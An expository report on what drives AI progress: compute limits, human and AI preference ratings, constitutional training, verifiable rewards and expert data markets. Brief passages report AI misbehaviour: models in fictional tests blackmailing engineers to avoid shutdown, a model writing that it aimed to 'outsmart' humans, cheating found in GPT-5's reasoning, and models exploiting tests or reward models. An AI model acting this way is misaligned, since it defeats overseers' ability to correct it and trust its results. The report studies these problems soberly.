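Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, questions whether labour explains so much of the acceleration. In the paper's model, progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. A company whose researchers become four times as productive has a strong incentive to give them four times the compute for experiments, because otherwise many of their ideas would go untested. Labour would then account for only 55 percent of the combined effect. Applying this share to METR's 80 percent attributes 44 percent of the acceleration to AI. The argument assumes that Anthropic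 followed this incentive, which the public evidence does not show. If extra chips were too scarce or expensive, AI's share would be larger.

I think the case for a later limit is stronger than the "no bottleneck" finding might suggest, because METR studied a company whose compute spending was growing fourfold a year.

 The assessment gives no direct evidence of what would happen if that growth stopped.

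### Chips, memory and power

In 2024, Epoch AI found that the supply of high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging limited the production of AI chips. High-bandwidth memory supplies the processor with data quickly enough to keep it busy, and advanced packaging is the manufacturing step that joins processor and memory in one unit. Manufacturers were expanding both, but the chip shortage in late 2026 shows that supply has not caught up. Mixture-of-experts models and long reasoning further increase demand for memory in particular.

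Power takes longer to expand than most parts of a data centre. The most recent US power stations above 3 gigawatts took about five years to build. Buying power from an existing plant can lead to disputes with other grid users. When Amazon sought 960 megawatts from a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, two utilities tried to limit it to 300 megawatts, arguing that the deal avoided shared grid costs. Epoch AI expected a developer to be able to add gas or solar power within three to five years, at about 40 percent of the cost of the chips, so a developer that plans early enough can relieve this shortage by spending more.

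In China, chips are the tighter limit. Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, had 7 percent of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China, and the Horinger site uses Huawei's own Ascend chips. The comparison shows how far apart the two countries' largest projects can be, but it does not measure the overall gap between the countries.

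Compute is still a bottleneck. Developers spend more on it with each generation of models, even though each unit of compute achieves more. The substitutes for scarce data have also added to demand. Efficiency helps a developer with few chips, as Kimi K2 shows, but competitors with many more chips can use the same methods.

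## Human preference ratings and AI feedback

Text and compute produce a model that is good at predicting text but not necessarily at answering requests. When researchers at OpenAI asked GPT-3 in French for a short story about a frog that travels to ancient Greece, it replied with three more requests for stories. To turn such models into assistants, developers paid people to rate the models' answers, and these ratings became another input that could run short.

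### Goals that people can recognise but not write down

In reinforcement learning, a model tries actions, receives a number called a reward, and becomes more likely to repeat actions that earned a high reward. In a video game, the score can serve as the reward. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) pointed out that many tasks have no such score. For example, it is unclear how to write a formula that scores a robot's scrambled eggs from its sensor readings, although a person can judge them by looking.

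A person can't score every attempt either, because these systems practise for hundreds or thousands of hours. So Christiano and colleagues trained a second network, the reward model, to predict a person's judgments, and used its predictions as the reward. Raters watched two video clips at a time, each one or two seconds long, and took three to five seconds on average to pick the better one. The researchers asked for comparisons because people gave them more consistently than scores.

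With 700 comparisons per task, simulated robots learned nearly as well as they did from the true reward. Atari games took 5,500 comparisons, with mixed results. The method also worked where no reward formula was available. A simulated robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons made in less than an hour. Human time already cost more than computing, with the team estimating about $36 in labour for 5,000 comparisons at the US minimum wage and about $25 in computing for an Atari game.

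Collecting all the raters' comparisons at the start of training did not work well. In Pong, the program sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and kept the ball in play endlessly. Raters therefore have to keep judging new behaviour as the model changes.

### Training an assistant on ratings

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied this method to GPT-3 and called the result InstructGPT. They hired about 40 contractors, who first wrote good answers to about 13,000 prompts for GPT-3 to imitate. For another 33,000 prompts, the contractors ranked between four and nine answers. A ranking of four answers contains 6 comparisons and a ranking of nine contains 36, so the contractors made roughly 200,000 to 1.2 million comparisons in total.

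The reward model gives each answer a score r. The Bradley-Terry formula, which dates from 1952, turns two scores into the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B:

P(A preferred to B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B))

Suppose someone asks why ice floats. Answer A explains that water expands as it freezes, and answer B only says that ice is light. If the reward model scores them 1.5 and 0.5, the formula gives a probability of 4.48 / (4.48 + 1.65), or 73 percent, that a rater prefers A. If the rater chose A, the penalty is −ln 0.73, or 0.31. If the rater chose B, the penalty is −ln 0.27, or 1.31, and training pushes the two scores towards each other 2.7 times as hard as it would have pushed them apart had the rater chosen A. The probability depends only on the difference between the scores. If 90 out of 100 raters prefer A, the best-fitting difference is ln(90/10), or 2.2.

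In the last stage, the language model practised on 31,000 more prompts. Training made answers with a high total more likely:

total = r(answer) − β × ln(p/p₀)

Here p is the probability that the model now gives the answer, and p₀ is the probability that it did so before this stage. With a β of 0.1, an answer that has become 100 times as likely loses 0.46 points. The penalty keeps the model's answers close to the kind that people rated, because the reward model's scores are less reliable for unfamiliar text.

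The ratings made a large difference. Contractors preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. On requests from OpenAI's customers, a modest amount of human work therefore improved the answers more than a hundredfold increase in model size did. Contractors preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3 85 percent of the time, or 71 percent when GPT-3 received a prompt with worked examples. Training this larger InstructGPT took less than 2 percent of the compute used for GPT-3. Existing labelled datasets were a poor replacement for the human work. Contractors preferred InstructGPT almost 80 percent of the time to versions of GPT-3 trained on two large public collections of language tasks.

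The contractors agreed with each other on only 73 percent of comparisons. The reward models predicted their choices with 72 percent accuracy, about as well as one contractor predicts another. Ouyang and colleagues also warned that they had trained the model on the preferences of mostly English speakers in the United States and Southeast Asia who followed OpenAI's instructions. Those instructions may explain some of the model's faults. For example, OpenAI told contractors to reward humility, which may be why InstructGPT would not give a definite answer when asked what happens when a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed.

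### Written principles in place of harmlessness ratings

Ratings collected for one goal can be wrong for the next. Anthropic's crowd workers had rewarded evasive replies to harmful requests, so its assistant often refused to discuss controversial subjects. Correcting this with human feedback would have required new ratings. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, instead wrote down what they wanted and had a model apply it. They started with a model that people had trained to be helpful but not to avoid harm, and proceeded as follows:

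1. Critique: The model answers a harmful request, such as one for help breaking into a neighbour's wifi. A program then asks it to criticise its answer according to a principle drawn at random from a written list, the "constitution".
2. Revision: The model rewrites the answer to remove the fault. It goes through critique and revision four times, with a new principle each time, and a fresh model trains on the revised answers.
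3. AI comparison: The newly trained model writes two answers to each harmful request. A separate model reads both along with a principle, such as a request to choose what a "wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would say, and gives a probability for each.
4. Training: A reward model learns from these probabilities and from human ratings of helpfulness. Reinforcement learning then proceeds as it did for InstructGPT.

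The critiques were often inaccurate or exaggerated, yet the revisions were generally less harmful than the original answers. For large models, skipping the critique made little difference. Using probabilities in the third step helped more. Training on "70 percent for A" worked much better than training on "A" because it recorded how close the comparison was.

People still supplied a good deal of the input.

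| Input | From people | From models |
|---|---|---|
| Principles | 16 for each stage | none |
| Requests meant to provoke harm | 42,496 | 140,335 |
| Helpfulness comparisons | 135,296 | none |
| Harmlessness comparisons | none | 182,831 |
| Comparisons for testing the models | 18,409 | none |

AI feedback thus completely replaced one kind of human rating and left the other in place. In tests, crowd workers found the resulting assistant less harmful than earlier ones trained on human ratings, at the same level of helpfulness. It was also almost never evasive.

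However, the comparison was not quite fair to human feedback. Bai and colleagues told the test raters to prefer thoughtful replies to evasive ones, but the people who gave the older ratings had not received that instruction. Some of the advantage therefore came from clearer goals, which new human raters could also have followed. With too much training, the AI-trained model became preachy and added stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to its replies.

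### A direct comparison of AI and human feedback

Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, compared the two sources more directly, using the same training method and the same pairs of answers for both. One reward model learned from the original human ratings and the other from ratings by PaLM 2 Large, a Google language model. People then judged the finished models on summaries of Reddit posts, helpful conversation and harmless conversation. For the first two tasks, the table shows how often they preferred the model to a baseline without feedback training. For the third, it shows the share of replies they judged harmless, which was 64 percent for the baseline.

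| Task | Human feedback | AI feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 73% | 71% |
| Summaries, adjusted for length | 61% | 59% |
| Helpful conversation | 64% | 63% |
| Helpful conversation, adjusted for length | 61% | 61% |
| Harmless conversation | 76% | 88% |
| Harmless conversation, adjusted for length | 78% | 91% |

In direct comparisons, the model trained on AI feedback beat the model trained on human feedback 50 percent of the time on summaries and 52 percent on helpful conversation, a statistical tie. For summaries, combining both kinds of feedback was no better than using human feedback alone.

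The reward model trained on AI ratings predicted people's choices between summaries 74 percent of the time, compared with 79 percent for the one trained on human ratings. For helpful conversation, the figures were 68 and 76 percent. The finished models still tied, which suggests that a reward model can be wrong about many individual pairs and still improve the model being trained.

The AI rater in the main test was much larger than the model being trained, so the gains might have come from copying a stronger model. To check this, Lee and colleagues repeated the summary test with a rater the same size as the model. People still preferred the trained model's summaries to the baseline's 68 percent of the time.

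The team estimated that, at 2023 prices, an AI rating cost 6 cents and a human rating 67 cents. They assumed that GPT-4 reads each pair twice and writes a short explanation each time, and that a human rater reads 304 words at 11 cents per 50 words. Rating the 92,000 comparisons in the summary dataset would therefore cost about $5,500 with AI or $62,000 with humans. The estimate excludes the cost of training raters and setting up the system. But Roodman and Bye's finding that model prices fall about 13-fold a year suggests that AI ratings are now much cheaper relative to human ratings than they were in 2023.

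### How laboratories use written principles now

The constitutions have become longer and more central to training. Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* explains that in January 2026 the company replaced its list of separate principles with a document that gives reasons for them, because it expects models that understand the reasons to handle new situations better. The document is about 20,000 words long, and Anthropic uses it in supervised and reinforcement learning, according to Rozenshtein, Frazier and Askell (2026) on *Scaling Laws*, a podcast from the legal publication Lawfare. Claude models use the constitution to write example conversations and answers and to rank possible responses, all of which can become training data for later versions.

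AI systems have also contributed to the principles. Anthropic asked earlier Claude models to comment on the constitution, and *Claude's Constitution* (2026) credits several of them alongside its human authors. The company also consulted outside experts and expects to ask specialists in law, philosophy, theology and psychology about future versions.

OpenAI has a similar document, the Model Spec, which it uses as a target for training and evaluation. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), dozens of employees have written parts of it and many more have reviewed it. OpenAI argues that this work will still be necessary as models get smarter. Intelligence can often replace detailed rules in mathematics, where answers are right or wrong, but it does not determine how to weigh values against each other.

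Other researchers have connected principles and ratings. *Generating Data-Driven Reasoning Rubrics for Domain-Adaptive Reward Modeling* (2026) describes methods from 2025 that infer the principles that would explain existing ratings. In *From Constitutions to Control* (2026), Gaebler, Isley and colleagues turned a constitution into a list of separate criteria and used AI feedback to estimate how much weight each should have. A developer can then see which criteria count most towards the reward and change the weight of a single one.

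A written principle does not guarantee the behaviour it describes. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) discusses tests from 2025 in which models from several companies sometimes blackmailed engineers in fictional scenarios to avoid a shutdown. Claude 4, then Anthropic's leading model family, was the first that the company assessed for such problems during training.

### Biases in AI raters

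AI raters sometimes choose an answer because of its position. When Lee and colleagues swapped the order of two summaries, their largest rater picked the same position both times in 18 percent of cases, and the smallest did so in 56 percent. Averaging the two results mostly solves this. If a rater gives whichever answer comes first a 70 percent chance, each answer averages 50 percent across the two orders, and the pair counts as a tie. But a tie gives the reward model little information about which answer is better, so a badly biased rater wastes many comparisons.

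The bias toward longer summaries is harder to correct because people share it. Summaries averaged 132 characters from the baseline model, 161 from the model trained on human feedback and 164 from the model trained on AI feedback. Adjusting for length halved both models' advantage over the baseline, from more than 20 points above an even split to about 10. The bias was not noticeably worse with AI feedback than with human feedback.

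AI raters can also be too agreeable. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) asked 15 language models to choose between two answers, then told them that the other answer was much better and asked them to reconsider. Across the 13 models with valid results, the median model changed its choice 91 percent of the time. In ordinary AI feedback, nobody argues with the rater, so this figure is weak evidence of how often its ratings are wrong. The finding matters more if the answers themselves contain pressure, such as a confident claim to be correct. The study also didn't test the strongest models available in 2026.

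Switching back to human raters would not remove a preference for agreement, since human ratings can contain it too. Gaebler and colleagues reduced the influence of such biases, including demographic ones, by giving them less weight in the reward, but this requires someone to identify the bias first.

### Choice blindness in human raters

Calling an AI rating biased assumes a better standard to compare it with, usually a human rating. Wu used a method from psychology to test how firm human ratings are. The method comes from a 2005 experiment in which people chose the more attractive of two faces and researchers secretly handed them the other photograph. Most did not notice the swap and explained why they had chosen the face they were handed, an effect psychologists call choice blindness.

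Wu recruited 50 people online and asked each to choose between two AI answers in 20 pairs from a public Anthropic dataset. After some of the choices, a new page showed the selected answer and asked for a reason. Four times per person, the page showed the rejected answer instead. Participants pointed out the swap in 9 percent of the 200 cases, and 39 of the 50 never did. One person chose a sensible explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star. When the page showed the rejected answer, a confused one that described Lucifer as a planet, the same person praised it as specific and accurate.

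The swap came after participants had chosen an answer, so it did not affect their choices, and the 91 percent who missed it did not necessarily give bad ratings. Some may also have noticed and said nothing, since 40 percent showed some sign of awareness during the task or in a later questionnaire. The experiment does show that a rater's written explanation is weak evidence of a firm preference. A more direct sign of the ratings' quality is that participants agreed with the dataset's original labels only 56 percent of the time, when guessing would give 50 percent.

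Written principles may have the same problem. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that people readily endorse abstract principles they have never thought about. They might respond differently to "AI should be honest" and "AI should not deceive users". The paper suggests testing such pairs of wordings before treating people's agreement as a considered view.

Unstable ratings do less damage if the errors are random. Suppose a fraction s of ratings is reversed at random. If raters originally prefer A with probability p, the reward model sees A win with probability:

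q = (1 − s) × p + s × (1 − p)

If raters prefer A 90 percent of the time and 16 percent of their ratings are reversed, 77 percent of the recorded ratings favor A. The best-fitting difference in scores falls from 2.2 to 1.2, but A still ranks first, and would until half the ratings were reversed. Wu found a similar effect in practice. Reversing about 16 percent of the labels halved the average score difference in a small reward model, and reversing 33 percent did the same in a larger one. Reversing 10 percent lowered the small model's accuracy by only 0.9 points, so a developer who checked only accuracy would probably miss the problem.

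Systematic errors are worse because collecting more ratings reinforces them. When Wu reversed the labels on only the 30 percent of pairs that were hardest to tell apart, the small model changed its choice on 40 percent of test pairs, nearly as many as when half of all labels were reversed. People and AI raters are also least certain about these hard pairs. Errors that favour persuasive writing can teach a model to convince raters of wrong answers.

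### Ordinary ratings and expert ratings

The shortage of ordinary preference ratings has largely ended. A developer that wants to know which of two summaries reads better, or which reply is less offensive, can get as many AI ratings as it needs at a small fraction of the human price. In the best direct test, models trained on AI ratings were as good as or better than models trained on human ratings. That test is from 2023 and used small models, but AI raters have improved since, and Anthropic now uses its own models to rank responses. Spending figures would be stronger evidence, but developers rarely publish them.

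People still decide what the ratings should reward, and they test the results. Writing a constitution requires care but not many people, so it doesn't create the same kind of shortage as collecting human ratings. AI judges that evaluate finished models need a separate accuracy check.

These findings don't necessarily extend to expert ratings. Judging everyday conversations and summaries of Reddit posts requires no specialist knowledge, so the results of Lee and colleagues don't show that an AI rater can replace a physician who checks a treatment plan. Some newer AI raters depend directly on experts. In *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (2026), the rater learns to write its own criteria and choose the better answer, guided by a copy of itself that receives expert-supplied criteria for each request.

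## Automatically checked answers in place of expert demonstrations

In mathematics, programming and games, a program can often determine which answer is right, whereas an AI rater gives an opinion about which is better. Developers have used such programs to train models without paying experts to demonstrate each solution. These demonstrations are expensive. OpenAI's contractors could write 13,000 everyday answers for InstructGPT, but solutions to olympiad problems have to come from people who can solve them.

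### Why checking is often easier than solving

Suppose the task is to find two whole numbers above 1 whose product is 8,633. Someone who tries the prime numbers in order needs 24 divisions to reach 89, the first that divides it evenly. Checking the answer, 89 × 97, takes one multiplication. With numbers of several hundred digits, the search can take longer than anyone could wait, while the multiplication still takes a fraction of a second. Similarly, a sorting program may take hours to write, but a test can run it on a thousand lists and confirm within seconds that each comes out in order.

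For some tasks, checking an answer is about as hard as producing it. To confirm that a chess move is the best one, a checker has to do much the same search as the player.

Where answers can be checked automatically, experts need to supply only each problem and its final answer, rather than the full solution that a demonstration requires. The same answer key can score any number of attempts.

### Training on checked answers

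A verifiable reward is a training reward that a program computes by checking the answer. DeepSeek's widely used method works in four steps:

1. Sample: The model writes several answers to the same question, each with its reasoning. Some randomness in the choice of words makes the answers differ.
2. Check: A program compares each final answer with the answer key, or runs the submitted code on a set of tests. A right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0.
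3. Compare: The program works out how far each reward is above or below the group's average. This number is the answer's advantage.
4. Update: Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely.

The formula for the advantage of answer i is:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose a model answers "What is 17 × 24?" four times and gets 408, 398, 418 and 384. Only the first is right, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25. The standard deviation is the square root of (0.75² + 3 × 0.25²)/4, or 0.433. The right answer's advantage is 0.75/0.433, or 1.73, and each wrong answer's is −0.25/0.433, or −0.58.

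| Right answers out of four | Advantage of each right answer | Advantage of each wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0 |
| 1 | 1.73 | −0.58 |
| 2 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| 3 | 0.58 | −1.73 |
| 4 | 0 | none |

A rare success therefore has a larger effect than a routine one. If all the answers are right or all are wrong, the model learns nothing from the question. A model that solves a problem 1 percent of the time has a 4 percent chance of producing at least one right answer in a group of four, and a 15 percent chance in a group of 16. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, notes that developers often sample far more answers per question with this method than with older ones, because each answer's advantage depends entirely on the others in its group.

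Two safeguards limit the update. One caps how much a single batch can change the probability of an answer. The other penalises the model for drifting too far from a reference version of itself, much like the penalty in InstructGPT's training.

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced the group comparison. The usual method until then was to train a second network, about as large as the model itself, to predict the expected reward. Using the group's average instead saves the memory and computation for that network. *DeepSeekMath* still scored answers with a learned reward model, which DeepSeek replaced with a program the following year.

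### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, applied the method to DeepSeek-V3-Base, a 671-billion-parameter model that had only been pretrained. They called the result DeepSeek-R1-Zero because they gave it no worked solutions to imitate at this stage. They rewarded it only for correct answers and for putting its reasoning and answer in the required format. They avoided learned reward models for reasoning tasks because, in long training runs, the model learns to get high scores from them without improving.

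On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high-school students, the model's accuracy rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent during training. Taking the most common of 16 answers to each problem raised it to 86.7 percent. Both results are well above the average human contestant's score. The model's answers also grew much longer, and it began to recheck its steps and try other approaches, although nobody had shown it examples of this.

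The run had 10,400 steps, each with 16 answers to each of 32 questions, or about 5.3 million answers. If an expert had spent five minutes grading each answer, the grading would have taken about 220 years of full-time work.

However, "Zero" describes only this stage. Guo and colleagues note that the pretraining data contained a lot of mathematics and code, including web pages with answers written by OpenAI's models. Pretraining enabled the model to produce plausible attempts, and reinforcement learning selected among them. The starting accuracy of 15.6 percent also mattered, because a group of 16 answers to a question with that success rate has a 93 percent chance of containing at least one right answer.

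R1-Zero's reasoning was also hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. For the main model, DeepSeek-R1, people rewrote some of the reasoning in a more natural style. A language model then produced thousands more examples like these, and people checked them. Human demonstrations were therefore still useful for making the reasoning readable.

### Learning without human games or problems

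Game-playing programs had dropped human examples years earlier. *Learning to Play* (2026) recounts that AlphaGo, DeepMind's first champion Go program, initially learned from databases of games, while its successor, AlphaGo Zero, learned by playing against itself. Silver, Hubert and colleagues extended self-play to chess and shogi (Japanese chess) with AlphaZero, described in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017).

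AlphaZero starts with random moves and knows only the rules. For each position, a network estimates the probability p that each move is worth playing and the expected result v. A search then uses these estimates to look ahead, which gives better move probabilities π. At the end of the game, the rules give the result z, which is 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Training reduces this error:

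loss = (z − v)² − Σ π × ln p

The first part trains the network to predict results. The second has the same form as the distillation loss for language models, with the search as the teacher. The full formula also has a term that keeps the parameters small. A better network improves the search, which then gives the network better moves to learn from.

After four hours of training, AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, a leading chess program that relied on features designed by human experts. In a 100-game match, the fully trained version won 28 games, drew 72 and lost none. AlphaZero used 5,000 chips to generate the games it trained on and 64 to train its networks.

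Chess has an advantage over most subjects because the rules score every game and a program that plays itself always has an opponent of its own strength. A language model needs new questions at the right difficulty, and in Zhao, Wu and colleagues' *Absolute Zero* (2025), the model writes these questions itself.

Each problem has a program, an input and an output. For example, a program might reverse a list and drop the first item, which turns [1, 2, 3] into [2, 1]. The model proposes the program and the input, and Python runs the program on the input to get the correct output. The model then has to predict the output, find an input that gives a certain output, or write a program that fits several input-output examples, and Python checks its answers.

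The model also earns a reward for proposing useful problems. If it solves a problem in a fraction s of its attempts, the reward is:

- 0 if s is 0 or 1
- 1 − s otherwise

A problem that the model solves one time in four gets a reward of 0.75, and one it solves three times in four gets 0.25. Impossible and trivial problems get no reward, which is consistent with the group formula, under which they produce no learning.

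A 7-billion-parameter coding model trained this way improved from 40.2 to 50.4 on an average of coding and mathematics tests. The best comparable model, trained on 57,000 human-selected problems, scored 48.6. But on the mathematics tests, that model scored 41.6 and the self-taught one 39.1, so human-selected problems were still better for learning mathematics. In a separate test, rewarding good proposals added only 1.4 points. As with R1-Zero, the model had already learned from human text in pretraining.

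Zhao and colleagues also reported a worrying case in which a Llama model trained with their method wrote that its aim was to "outsmart" groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans. The checks on its answers did not score its reasoning, so they did not discourage such text.

### Proofs and programs in 2026

Guo and colleagues left proofs out of their training data because it was hard to tell whether a proof was correct. Formal proofs solve this problem. In a formal proof, a computer has checked every step down to the basic rules of logic (Hales 2026, *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*). Lean is a programming language for writing such proofs.

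AI systems produced several major formal proofs in 2026. According to Xena's *FLT* (2026), a post on a blog about mathematicians learning Lean, an internal Anthropic model completed a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in September. This was the last unformalised theorem on a 20-year-old list of 100. In November, the number theorist Levent Alpöge, working with Anthropic's Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers from 1859. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) notes that there was no conventional paper, only Lean code and a four-page note.

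The code had 17 million lines, yet volunteers confirmed the proof in about a day. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes four checks:

- Experts had already vetted the statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's main library.
- Dozens of people compiled the code without errors.
- Two tools confirmed that the code proves exactly that statement.
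- Several independent programs checked the proof, including two that come with formal proofs that they cannot accept a false one.

People still helped find the proof. Alpöge guided the search and credited Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026).

Models have also improved quickly at programming. METR measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes people, and it originally found that the length of task the leading models could complete doubled every four months. In November 2026, METR added much longer tasks and found that some abilities were still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes reporting by MIT Technology Review.

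Developers rarely publish how they trained these models, so the results can't show how much of the progress came from verifiable rewards. Epoch AI's comparison of trends on four measures gives indirect evidence. Progress sped up on three of them, which draw mostly on mathematics and programming, where programs can check answers. It did not speed up on the fourth, WeirdML, which is also scored automatically but gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that recent training did not focus on such conditions. If so, automatic checking is not enough to speed up progress on a task unless developers also train on similar tasks. However, the WeirdML data cover only about a year before reasoning models, so they could miss a real speed-up.

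### Where automatic checks fail

A model can sometimes pass a test without doing the task. If a coding exercise always tests the same three inputs, a program that stores the three expected outputs gets full marks. Hidden and varied tests make this harder. DeepSeek had a model write programs that generate test inputs, used known correct solutions to remove faulty tests, and kept tests that caught known wrong solutions. But tests can catch only the mistakes somebody anticipated. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes an evaluation in which METR used AI to review GPT-5's reasoning and found many cases of cheating.

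Formal proofs have a related weakness, because the checker doesn't test whether the statement is the one people meant. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right and compiles, stating that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when n is at least 3. But Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. Nobody could prove this false statement, but a proof of a true statement that is easier than the intended one would pass. Of 290 theorems that OpenAI published with Lean code in October 2026, about 38 had code that did not state the paper's main result, though OpenAI had not claimed that it did.

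Checking the statement can itself take expert work. A formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a vast theorem in algebra, depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. The Xena post reports that its author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the definitions of the classification's most exceptional groups.

Bugs in proof checkers are another possible loophole. AI models found a number of such bugs in 2026, and some people worried that models would exploit them instead of writing proofs. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, had not seen a model do this unless someone asked it to. Two checkers, one of them written by Breitner, have formal proofs of their own reliability, which address this risk.

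Scoring only the final answer can also reward bad reasoning. DeepSeek's training data included 22,000 multiple-choice science questions with four to eight options. A model that guesses at random four times on a four-option question has a 68 percent chance of being right at least once, and training then reinforces every step that led to the lucky guess. The effect of random guesses averages out over many questions because the same kind of guess usually fails, but training continues to reinforce a shortcut that works more often than chance, such as choosing the most detailed option. Formal proofs avoid this problem because the checker examines every step.

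Other tasks have clear outcomes that take too long to observe. Guo and colleagues did little reinforcement learning on software engineering because the tests ran slowly, and R1 improved little on those tasks. Checking R1-Zero's 5.3 million answers at one second each would have taken a thousand computers about an hour and a half. Checking each with a week-long laboratory experiment would have taken about 100,000 years of laboratory time. Simulations can replace some experiments, but only where they are accurate enough.

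No program can establish whether an essay is moving or a policy is fair, because there is no agreed way to check. DeepSeek used learned reward models for writing and general helpfulness, but only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because longer training led the model to exploit them.

### Whether the gains carry over to unchecked tasks

Training on checked tasks would matter far more if it also improved work that no program can check. There is good evidence that training on one kind of checkable task improves performance on others. Zhao and colleagues trained their model only on Python problems, yet its average mathematics score rose from 23.9 to 39.1. DeepSeekMath's training on checked answers used only questions from two English-language collections, but the model also improved on Chinese mathematics tests.

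Evidence is weaker for tasks whose answers aren't checked automatically. Guo and colleagues tested DeepSeek-R1 before and after each training stage, so its progress on the two kinds of task can be compared. The first reinforcement learning stage rewarded the model for answers that passed automatic checks and for keeping to one language. The final stage added rewards for helpfulness and harmlessness. AIME and LiveCodeBench, a programming test, are scored automatically. In AlpacaEval and ArenaHard, a language model judges which of two answers people would prefer.

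| Test | First stage: before | First stage: after | Final stage: before | Final stage: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| LiveCodeBench | 57.5 | 63.5 | 64.6 | 65.9 |
| AlpacaEval | 50.1 | 55.8 | 62.1 | 87.6 |
| ArenaHard | 77.0 | 73.2 | 75.6 | 92.3 |

The first stage raised the mathematics score by 15 points but had mixed effects on the two preference tests. Those scores rose sharply only when the reward included preferences. DeepSeek used ArenaHard's prompt format to create its preference data, so some of the final gain may come from practice for that test. Even so, training on automatically checked answers alone did little to improve this model's general helpfulness.

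This is one model from early 2025, and the preference tests measure general appeal, not expert judgment. According to Newsroom America, the central question is still how far the gains carry over, and models remain weaker at research tasks that need judgment than at coding.

### Checkable and uncheckable work

Chess and Go programs no longer need expert examples, because the rules are enough to generate practice games and score them. In mathematics and programming, developers need far fewer worked solutions, but the shortage has shifted to hard problems, reliable tests and correct formal statements, which skilled people often have to write. Guo and colleagues similarly concluded that progress in reasoning depends on hard questions, a reliable checker and enough compute rather than on large-scale human annotation.

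The shortage of expert demonstrations has persisted for tasks that have no reliable check. DeepSeek still used human annotation to create training examples for those tasks and did only brief reinforcement learning on them.

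## Expert-written tasks, demonstrations and rubrics

Developers can grade a coding exercise by running tests, but they pay professionals to define good and bad work for tasks that no program can grade, such as writing a financial analysis or an advertisement. AI companies have spent billions of dollars on detailed standards for such work, according to the 凤凰网 feature *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them", 2026).

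### The market for expert data

Mercor, the best-documented seller of expert data, started in 2023 as a recruitment platform that matched technology companies with engineers abroad. It changed its business when AI developers kept asking it for professionals who could produce training data. Mercor's gross revenue was $614 million in the first half of 2026, about 70 percent more than in all of 2025, according to financial documents seen by The Information. About 91 percent of that $614 million came from makers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT. Its customers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

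About two thirds of this money goes to the contractors who do the work, according to *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese summary of that report. That would be roughly $410 million in six months. Mercor pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, or at least $133 each on average, according to *The work of helping AI destroy work* (The Star, 2026).

Sacra, which estimates the revenue of private companies, puts Mercor's annualised gross revenue at $3 billion at the end of October 2026, up from $760 million at the end of 2025 and $35 million at the end of 2024. Annualised revenue projects recent sales over a full year, so for a fast-growing company it is far higher than revenue over the past twelve months.

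Scale AI, Surge AI and Handshake sell similar services. Hornstein and Weinberg's *Handshake, Mercor Revenue Surges on Demand for Human Contractors to Train AI* describes rapid growth at Handshake too, from contracts with lawyers, doctors and people with PhDs. These private companies don't have to publish accounts, so Mercor's figures can't give the size of the market. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* reports that AI companies' spending on outside data has risen to billions of dollars a year over the past two years.

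Forethought notes that Scale AI and similar companies have also shifted from crowd workers to specialists with credentials. But ordinary rating work has not disappeared. The Chinese feature follows a writer, given the pseudonym Katya, who joined Mercor after losing her content marketing job to AI. Her first project called for detailed professional standards, and Mercor cancelled it within days. In her second, she rated chatbot conversations for tone and how well the chatbot followed instructions, and many of the users seemed to be practising their English. Spending on experts has clearly grown, but no public figures show how much developers still spend on simpler labels.

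### What experts produce

A demonstration shows a model how to do a task. In Project Mercury, for example, OpenAI reportedly paid former investment bankers to build financial models, giving it worked examples of a skill that finished spreadsheets don't show.

A training environment is a simulated workspace where a model practises tasks and is scored automatically. In 2026, Mercor bought Deeptune, a startup whose team had spent two years recreating hundreds of business applications for such environments, according to Mercor's chief executive, Foody (2026), in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*.

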